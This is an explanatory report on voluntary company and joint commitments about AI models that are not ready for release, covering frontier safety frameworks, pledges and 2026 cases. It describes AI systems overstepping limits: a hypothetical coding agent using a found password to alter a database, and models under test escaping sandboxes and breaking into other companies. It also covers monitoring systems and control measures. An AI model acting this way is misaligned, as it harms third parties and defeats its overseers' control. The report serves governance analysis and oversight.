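# Voluntary commitments on AI systems that are not ready for release

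## What are voluntary commitments on AI systems that are not ready for release?

Companies that build advanced AI have publicly promised to repair, restrict or hold back systems that do not meet a safety standard. Most of these promises are voluntary, so a developer can change or drop them, and no outside body can punish a breach. Companies usually make them in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does about the results. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with frameworks by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

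An AI system is unready if it exists or is still in training and does not meet the deployment standard for its next stage. The deployment standard is the conditions that a developer or a shared code sets for using a system at a given stage, such as general release or acting without supervision. Readiness therefore depends on what someone wants to do with the system next.

A language model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. An agent is a model with tools that let it run commands and change files as well as write text. Suppose a company has built a coding agent that writes software very well but now and then exceeds its permissions. When asked to fix a bug in one folder, it finds a password in a log file and uses it to alter a database that nobody had mentioned.

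### The stages of a model's life

During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights and tests the result, ideally in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where an exposed password wouldn't give access to anything valuable. Internal deployment comes next, when the company's staff use the model for real work. Restricted release gives selected outsiders access on conditions the developer sets, and general release makes the model available to the public, usually through the company's servers. Some developers also publish the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model.

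In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI groups these steps into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company cannot yet count on a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, so it relies on sandboxes and monitoring and gives frontier models no live internet access. Once staff or customers are using the model for practical work, the company has to rely more on alignment.

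The coding agent can therefore pass at one stage and fail at the next. In the sandbox, its bad habit is a research finding. The agent may even be fit for internal deployment if an engineer reviews every change before it takes effect, because the engineer would see the database edit. It is not fit for unsupervised deployment, in which the system takes actions that no person reviews beforehand. Unsupervised deployment can happen inside the company as easily as outside it.

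Developers write such differences into their standards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before external deployment, but not before internal deployment or further development. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers "high-risk" internal use. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with strong hacking skills needs protection against theft, safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and safeguards against malicious users before external release.

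The risk of misuse by strangers rises roughly with each stage, but the risk of an agent overstepping may not. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that OpenAI's staff may connect internal models to the company's code, chat system and infrastructure. An outside customer would not normally have that access. The harm can also reach people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not aboard.

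### How a developer finds a shortfall

A model is sometimes not ready for release because it has become too good at something. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower risk from a model, such as misuse filters, access limits, monitoring and protection against theft. One of OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds covers models that can automate an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores set in advance and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower, more expensive evidence, such as attack exercises by human experts.

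OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to draw that ability out. It can therefore act before it is certain that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical, its top capability level, and it then tightened monitoring of the model. Crossing a threshold raises the standard that a system's safeguards must meet, and the system is unready only while its safeguards fall short of that standard.

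Safeguards can also fail their own tests. The xAI framework that METR excerpted allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders could check figures like these, although a precise limit can still be lax, as the one on dishonesty is. Google relies more on judgement. For its most serious thresholds, an internal body must approve a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

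Neither kind of test is sure to catch the coding agent, because it misbehaves only occasionally, so a developer has to monitor it while it works. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can go through the whole record before the system alerts a person. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face intrusion through this system, it got an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026). This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI built the expanded system with that incident in mind.

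Frontier safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophe, so a system can be plainly unready in the everyday sense and still fall outside these commitments. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that wrecks one customer's database falls far below that threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

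### What a frontier safety framework contains

Most frameworks have roughly the same structure, an if-then rule with supporting provisions. METR identified nine common parts. The developer names its capability thresholds, says when it will test for them, and commits to testing hard enough to bring out a model's full ability. It describes how it will protect the weights from theft and which safeguards it will apply in deployment. It also sets conditions for halting deployment and for halting development, and describes arrangements for oversight and for revising the policy.

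All twelve policies provided for oversight and allowed the developer to make revisions, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development.

Halting deployment and halting development address different dangers. G42, an Emirati company, promises to restrict deployment if it lacks the necessary deployment safeguards, and to pause development if it cannot secure the model against theft. Pausing development makes sense in the second case because a model can be stolen before it is released. Meta's policy separates the two halts by the severity of the risk. The company will not release a model at its "high" risk level, and it will stop developing one at "critical" if it cannot reduce the risk.

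Someone still has to decide whether the condition holds. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Anthropic has moved somewhat away from the if-then form. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and provides for external review.

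### What a developer can do with an unready system

The options run from mending the system to destroying it, and a developer will often combine several.

| Option | Applied to the coding agent | Main cost | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Retrain it to stay within its permissions | Delay and computing power, with no guarantee of success | Yes, if it keeps the old weights |
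| Add safeguards | Hide passwords from it and monitor its actions | Computing power, false alarms, slower work | Yes |
| Restrict access | Offer it only to vetted firms that review its changes | Lost sales and the work of vetting | Yes, though not harm already done |
| Keep for internal use | Let only staff use it | Lost sales, and continued risk to the company and others | Yes, with the same exception |
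| Withhold | Put it on the shelf | Lost sales and possibly ground lost to rivals | Yes |
| Stop training | Halt the run before the agent grows more capable | Delayed research and idle equipment | Yes |
| Delete | Erase every copy of the weights | The whole investment in training | No, short of training it again |

In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and left its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use in operation, which is a large overhead on every task the coding agent performs. Keeping work paused costs money, but OpenAI can stop it quickly. IT之家 reported that the company has a control that can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order.

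The word "unreleased" can describe a system that nobody uses, which is withholding in the strict sense, or one that the company still uses internally. This is one reason to ask what a company means by the word. Keeping a system for internal use deserves some suspicion as a safety measure, because the company gives up sales but keeps most of the benefit to its own research, and the agent continues to act.

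Developers rarely even promise to delete a model. In version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced, Anthropic said it would delete a model's weights if it could neither meet its security standard nor find an adequate interim measure. If deployment safeguards failed, it promised only to withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one until it had fixed the problem.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. A company that runs the coding agent on its own servers can switch it off, patch it or block a user, but it can do none of this to copies that strangers hold. METR notes that deployment safeguards work only while the weights stay securely with the developer. Google likewise says it protects weights because anyone who obtains them may be able to remove the safeguards. Yet Google's framework also lets the company accept weaker security where it judges that the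 benefits of open release outweigh the risks, so an irreversible release can rest on the same kind of internal judgement as a reversible one.

### Four kinds of rule

A company's own policy is the loosest of the rules that may apply to a system that is not ready for release, because the company writes it, interprets it and can change it. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0 in February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July. Changes can tighten a policy as well as loosen it. For example, version 3.2 gave Anthropic's oversight trust the power to approve the choice of external reviewers, according to the company's version history.

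In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise, as in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). One signatory cannot quietly rewrite the shared text, though it can leave the pledge or ignore it. A voluntary commitment regime is a set of public promises that developers may join, change or leave, with nobody empowered to punish a breach. Company policies and joint pledges both fit this definition.

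Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code sets out one way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply to companies whether or not they sign. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

Unlike voluntary commitments, binding law applies whether or not a developer agrees to it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. They must explain how they set thresholds and apply safeguards, but the law leaves much of the content to them. A commitment that began as voluntary can therefore become legally binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California and New York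 and for the EU's rules.

One developer can be under all four at once, which makes it hard to tell what it must do from what it has only said it will do. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to meet the baseline requirements of the Californian and European rules. The company's Preparedness Framework remains in place and, according to the announcement (OpenAI, 2026), includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Those extra practices are voluntary, so a regulator applying only the legal baseline could not act if OpenAI dropped one.

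### What it means to have no enforcement body

An enforcement body can demand records, order a company to withdraw a product, and impose a penalty. Without one, the developer of the coding agent judges how often the agent oversteps, whether that rate meets the standard, and whether the standard was sensible. In its first review of its own compliance, for example, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing the tests made them worse. Anthropic may well have been right, but no one outside the company had a say in the decision.

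In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave up several earlier commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on those commitments and that dropping them would make later cooperation harder, both between companies and with governments. He gave Anthropic credit for saying so openly and in advance. He also allowed that a company may have strong reasons to walk back a mistaken promise, but thought that doing so would hurt the company even then. Mowshowitz concluded that "the central principle is trust", because Anthropic can change the new policy at any time.

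Breaking a voluntary commitment has these consequences only if somebody notices. If the coding agent's developer had promised that an engineer would check every action, then quietly stopped the checks to save money, customers who had relied on the promise would have good reason to leave. But the logs that would show the checks had stopped are on the developer's own servers.

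## What have developers promised to do with such systems?

Judging whether a developer has broken a promise starts with the wording, which varies a good deal between promises. Some promises commit a company to test a model but leave it free to do as it likes with the result. Others tie the release decision to the result, and a few also cover training. For each promise, it helps to check what triggers it, which stages of a model's life it covers, what the company must then do, who decides whether the trigger has been met, and what exceptions it allows.

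### The White House commitments of July 2023

The first joint pledge came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September.

The companies promised to have their own staff and outside testers red-team new models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. They would work towards sharing information about risks, guard unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal employees, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They would help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish each model's abilities, limits and proper uses. They also promised to prioritise research on risks to society and to build systems that help with the world's greatest challenges.

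None of the eight commitments covered what a company should do if testing went badly. One example is the coding agent that fixes bugs well but occasionally uses a password it isn't authorized to use. Its developer could hire a red team, learn about this behavior, describe it in the published report and release the agent the same day without breaking any commitment. The pledge also applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, which at the time were GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Only the commitment on weights explicitly mentioned unreleased models, and it dealt with theft, not with what the company itself might do with them.

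The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. No one is responsible for deciding when that has happened. A company could argue that California's Senate Bill 53 or the EU's AI Act has already ended the commitments, and a critic could argue that neither law covers enough of the same issues.

The change of administration has also weakened the pledge. On 23 January 2025, President Donald Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The commitments arguably still stand, because an order to officials cannot release companies from their own promises, but the administration that asked for them is no longer in office. They survive most clearly as a paragraph in the Seoul commitments, whose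 signatories affirmed the same eight practices in almost the same words.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Ten months after the White House pledge, sixteen companies made considerably stronger commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included all seven White House signatories, along with newcomers such as xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral AI, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu. Each of the sixteen promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

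The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* commit each company to assessing the risks of its model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It also promises to describe the safeguards that will keep risk below those thresholds, and to set out a process for going ahead with development or deployment only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below them. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

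The last two steps are different kinds of promise. The ordinary rule is a promise to have a procedure, which the company fulfils, strictly speaking, by writing the procedure down and following it. The final step is a promise to give up the model, but it applies only "in the extreme", where mitigations "cannot be applied". The UK government likewise presented it as a measure for the most extreme circumstances. A developer that expects to find a safeguard eventually has therefore promised only to wait, under a procedure it designed itself.

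The company also makes the judgments at nearly every step. It should take advice on its thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it decides what is appropriate. The signatories did agree that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which gives outsiders something to check. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions would meet that requirement, but a threshold of "unacceptable danger" would not.

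The commitments have several loopholes. A company may withhold details of how it is keeping them if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, though it should still share those details with trusted actors such as its government. It must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its risks, so it can comply by reporting that none do. It may also change its approach as the science develops, if it publicly explains why.

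The most awkward gap may be in the definition of "frontier AI", which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Read literally, the commitments don't cover the newest model of a developer a few months behind the leaders, even if that model is far more capable than any that existed when the developer signed. The signatories probably did not mean this, and a company that relied on it would look evasive.

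The commitments have no end date. The UK government last added signatories to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 7 February 2025, shortly before the French summit. The commitments are still the only joint pledge in which these companies have agreed that they might have to abandon a model.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Despite its name, the Accord concerns frontier models in general, whether or not they are more intelligent than people. It uses the term "super intelligence" because Trump had decided that federal agencies should say that instead of "artificial intelligence".

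Five chief executives signed the Accord: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relayed reports that Zuckerberg had pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their companies are therefore outside the Accord, though still under the Seoul commitments.

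In the one-page text, each company commits to building "four layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quoted at length. The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biological security and chemical threats. These controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and makes sure any problems get fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that the company brings in to make the same check. The fourth is a committee of independent board members, which receives reports from everyone else and must also ensure that the company fixes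 what they find.

The clause about hacking clearly arose from incidents that developers had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

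The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to draw up standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Musk described it as "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). That description is odd, because each company hires its own auditor and none of the four layers involves rivals inspecting one another.

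The National Law Review noted that the Accord contains no penalties, names no federal agency to supervise it and creates no government certification. It also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test or what the auditor must report. Companies do not have to publish the results, so the public may have to rely on a company's own word that an audit went well. The government has no role in the checks, although in June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

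### Working controls and failing models

For a system that is not ready, the missing penalties may matter less than a gap in the promise. The second and third layers concern whether a company's controls work, not whether the system behaves well. If the coding agent's developer installs a monitor that catches every misused password, the internal team and an outside auditor can both confirm that the monitor is reliable while the agent continues to misuse passwords.

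The Accord's opening calls for processes that ensure a company's technology "behaves as intended" and that the company promptly resolves any issues. Two of the layers repeat the duty to fix problems found by the checks. But the text sets no time limit more specific than "promptly", and no clause requires the company to keep the agent away from customers until then. The board committee must hear about the problem and make sure it is fixed, but the National Law Review pointed out that nothing prescribes what the committee must do when an auditor finds something serious.

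On a stricter reading of the first layer, a company that knowingly released an agent with this habit would struggle to maintain that its controls ensured its models did not access systems in unintended ways. Critics would be right to press this reading. The company could reply that it had promised controls and had them, or that it had judged one misused password in ten thousand tasks to be tolerable. Because the clause sets no threshold, neither side could settle the argument from the text.

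On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI said it was holding back the planned release of its Astra 6.1 model because the model had not met safety standards in internal tests, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The Accord would not have required this. OpenAI was applying its own deployment standard.

### The Accord's first deadlines

The Accord had no dates at first. On 3 December 2026, the six companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. Trump had announced this task force in October, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, attended in xAI's place.

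The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

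Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observed that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The order is also slightly strange, because companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to check. The standards are internal, so each company writes its own. An auditor who arrives early might help make those standards stricter, or might end up confirming that a company meets standards it chose because it could meet them.

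The task force was to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by around the beginning of February 2027. The companies' first standards and board meetings should therefore come just before the government gives its view of AI risk.

### Conditions on release in company frameworks

The joint pledges leave most of the detail to each company. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all attach safety conditions to release, but the triggers for those conditions differ.

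OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of model capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could create new ones. The levels apply to three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up the development of better models. OpenAI has promised not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

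Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened their definitions so that the strictest rules would apply to the most serious threats, and described a fuller risk assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. The company also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which is good practice, but the framework's firmest conditions apply only at the critical levels.

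Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. Meta assesses how much a model would help someone carry out any of the catastrophic scenarios it lists. If the model would help significantly without making the attack possible by itself, Meta rates the risk as high and will not release the model until it has reduced that risk. If the model would uniquely enable the attack, Meta rates the risk as critical.

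Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, is unrelated to OpenAI's newer document of the same name. Under it, Microsoft tracks how useful a model is for weapons of mass destruction, how skilled it is at offensive cyber operations, and how well it can act autonomously on complex tasks. Before deployment, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

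Most of these conditions depend on a word such as "sufficiently" or "acceptable", so it matters who decides whether they are met. OpenAI's leadership decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, and Microsoft leaves the decision to executive officers or their delegates. These people are also responsible for their company's products and revenue. xAI's numerical limits leave less room for judgement once the test results are in, but the company chose the tests and the limits and can change both.

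The documents contain several exceptions to these commitments. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. Google allows for weaker security in open releases. Meta promises to protect a critical-risk model from theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which is a surprising limit for a model that could enable a catastrophe.

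### Which promises cover training and internal use?

A condition on release does little about a model that escapes from a test environment or misbehaves while staff are using it. The frameworks differ much more on testing and internal use than on release.

OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework did not yet specify those safeguards, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time. That version called for a halt to further development until the company had specified them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced the first model to reach Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person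 guiding each step. The announcement also discussed which safeguards such a model needs.

Much of the framework that OpenAI was rewriting dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was also adding safeguards earlier in development, and in August it said its work on monitoring, alignment and containment covered every stage of training. This practice is, for now, broader than the written rule of 2025, and OpenAI could narrow it again without breaking that rule.

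Meta promises to stop developing a critical-risk model and to limit access to it to a small number of experts. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. As written, this is one of the broadest of these promises, because it sets no higher bar for stopping development than for stopping deployment. Anthropic's promise to pause was once firmer than any of these, but the company loosened it in February 2026. Google's rule on misuse and xAI's numerical limits do not require a halt to development.

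Internal use gets less attention than either training or release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI's rule on large-scale internal use "probably" covers models with strong hacking skills, which suggests that the rule is unclear. For AI self-improvement, High capability triggers only security controls, meaning protection against theft. This is a curious choice, because a model that speeds up AI research creates much of its risk when the company's own researchers use it, even if no one steals it.

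Google covers internal use better, because its rule on such models extends to internal use that is "high-risk". Meta's framework limits internal use indirectly, because a high-risk model stays with the core research team and so should not spread through the company. Microsoft's promise to pause development and deployment ought to include internal use, but a company that wanted to keep a model running for its own staff could argue that this is not "deployment".

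The joint pledges are similarly uneven. The Accord expressly covers training and deployment, and its first layer would have a company monitor a model it is still working on. The Seoul commitments cover development and deployment but do not explicitly mention internal use. A promise not to develop a model at all would presumably rule out using it internally, but the ordinary process for less extreme cases leaves internal use to each company.

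### Promises by Chinese developers

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen companies to sign the Seoul commitments. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. All three have made the same promise as OpenAI and Google not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below a threshold. But in early 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's index of company frameworks, listed all three as not having published one. It listed Nvidia and Mistral too, so the problem was not limited to Chinese companies. Without published thresholds, outsiders cannot tell when the promise should take effect.

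DeepSeek and Alibaba did not join the Seoul commitments, but they did sign China's own AI Safety Commitments, which seventeen companies agreed to through an industry alliance in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has analysed how closely that pledge mirrors the Seoul one. The two are most alike on red-teaming, internal safety teams, security and transparency. But like the White House commitments of 2023, the Chinese pledge has no equivalent of Seoul's promise to give up a model, which is the decision that matters most for an unready system.

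In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, published the closest Chinese counterpart to a frontier safety framework. It sets "red lines" that a model should not cross. Chinese companies can use it as a template, but it does not commit any company that has not adopted it.

### The promises side by side

| Promise | Trigger | Stages covered | Required action | Who decides | Main exceptions |
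|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | A new model stronger than those on the market | Testing and release; theft protection before release | Test, protect the weights, publish a report | The company | Ends when similar regulation takes effect |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risk at or above a threshold | Development and deployment | Proceed only if the remaining risk is below the threshold; otherwise abandon the model | The company, with outside advice "as appropriate" | Secrecy on safety or commercial grounds; approach may change if the company explains why |
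| White House Accord, September 2026 | None specific to a failing model | Training and deployment | Run controls, have them audited, report to the board, fix problems | The company; its auditor assesses the controls | None stated, but no duty to withhold a model |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Release, some internal use, and development at Critical | Put sufficient safeguards in place first | Company leadership, on internal advice | May relax requirements in response to a rival |
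| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Release, and high-risk internal use of models that speed up AI research | Reduce risk to an acceptable level | An internal body | May accept weaker security for open release |
| Meta, 2025 | High or critical risk | Release at high; development at critical | Withhold the model, or stop developing it | The company | Theft protection only where "commercially practicable" |
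| Microsoft, 2025 | A serious risk in a tracked area | Development and deployment | Add safeguards, and pause if they are not enough | Executive officers or delegates | May weigh benefits against remaining risk |
| xAI | A score outside a numerical limit | Deployment | Do not deploy | The company, by its chosen tests | The company may change the limits |

Most of these rows don't cover the coding agent, because the damage it does falls well short of catastrophe. xAI's test for dishonesty might apply, but only if the agent also lied. The Accord's clause on models that access systems in unintended ways describes the agent's behaviour most closely. A developer that signed the Accord has promised to watch for this behaviour and correct it, but may keep selling the agent while doing so.

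## What have developers done with systems that were not ready?

In 2026, developers kept some models from the public, changed others before releasing them, and dealt with several failures only after a model had got into someone else's computers. The five cases below differ in what fell short, who noticed, how the developer responded, whether any commitment required that response, and how much of the account an outsider could check.

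### Restricted release: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release it to the general public. The model had become too good at breaking into software. In a few weeks of testing, it had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、同社史上最高性能のAI「Mythos」発表 危険性を踏まえ一般公開見送り* (2026). Some were in major operating systems and web browsers, and one had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically in security and attributed the skill to its general coding and reasoning ability. Engineers with no security training had also quickly used it to produce working attacks, so an amateur with access might have been able to do the same.

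Anthropic discovered all this in its own tests and chose a restricted release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access for defensive work to large companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and planned to add more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. This would give defenders a chance to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. By June the preview had gone to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

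No commitment clearly required any of this. Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and Mowshowitz observed that the new version set no condition that a model had to meet before deployment. On his reading, Anthropic still promised to hold back an unsafe model while the company was ahead of its rivals. It may have been ahead, since Mythos led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks that R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* compared using Anthropic's own figures. But Anthropic would have decided for itself whether it was ahead. The Seoul promise to give up a model did not apply, because it covers only risks that no safeguard can reduce.

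R&D World suggested that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because it was short of computing power. Three days before the announcement, the company had stopped subscribers from using Claude through certain outside agent programs, and a closed programme sends scarce capacity to the most valuable customers. The shortage probably played some part, but it does not explain the whole decision. A company that was only short of capacity could have raised the price or kept a waiting list, and would have had less reason to put extra safeguards on the version it eventually released. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise hostile to Anthropic, quoted that statement without disputing it.

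Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate for any of its security tests and had not compared Mythos with ordinary tools for finding flaws in code. Without a false-positive rate, it was hard to know how many of the "thousands" of vulnerabilities were real. By November, however, the security firm VulnCheck could count 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, as Infosecurity Magazine wrote in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger suggests that Mythos could find real flaws, but that the defenders' head start helped less than Anthropic had hoped because finding flaws was much quicker than fixing them.

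Anthropic partly lifted the restriction in June. According to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), it released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful model for wider use, with added safeguards. It kept Mythos for selected users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two September versions are one model with different levels of safeguards. The same weights can therefore be ready for one group of users but not another, depending on the filters around them.

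### Release with safeguards: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI decided on the evening of 6 August 2026 that Astra might have reached its Critical level. It made this public the next day, through Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and its own website. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

Most of the evidence came from OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes one in which experts told Astra to find a way into a widely used web browser. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built a working attack from previously unknown flaws. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official version, so they asked Astra to adapt the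 attack, which took another 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI defines the Critical level by attacks on hardened systems, so Irregular's tests alone would not have settled whether Astra had reached it. OpenAI based its decision on its own more alarming results. A later test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supports that decision. In December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The conditions favored the models, since the institute had turned off their safeguards, used no active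 defenders and, through a setup error, given them extra access at the start.

Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI had a written rule for this situation, dating from April 2025. The table compares that rule with what the company did.

| What the framework asked for at Critical | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Announced stricter controls on 7 August and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them |
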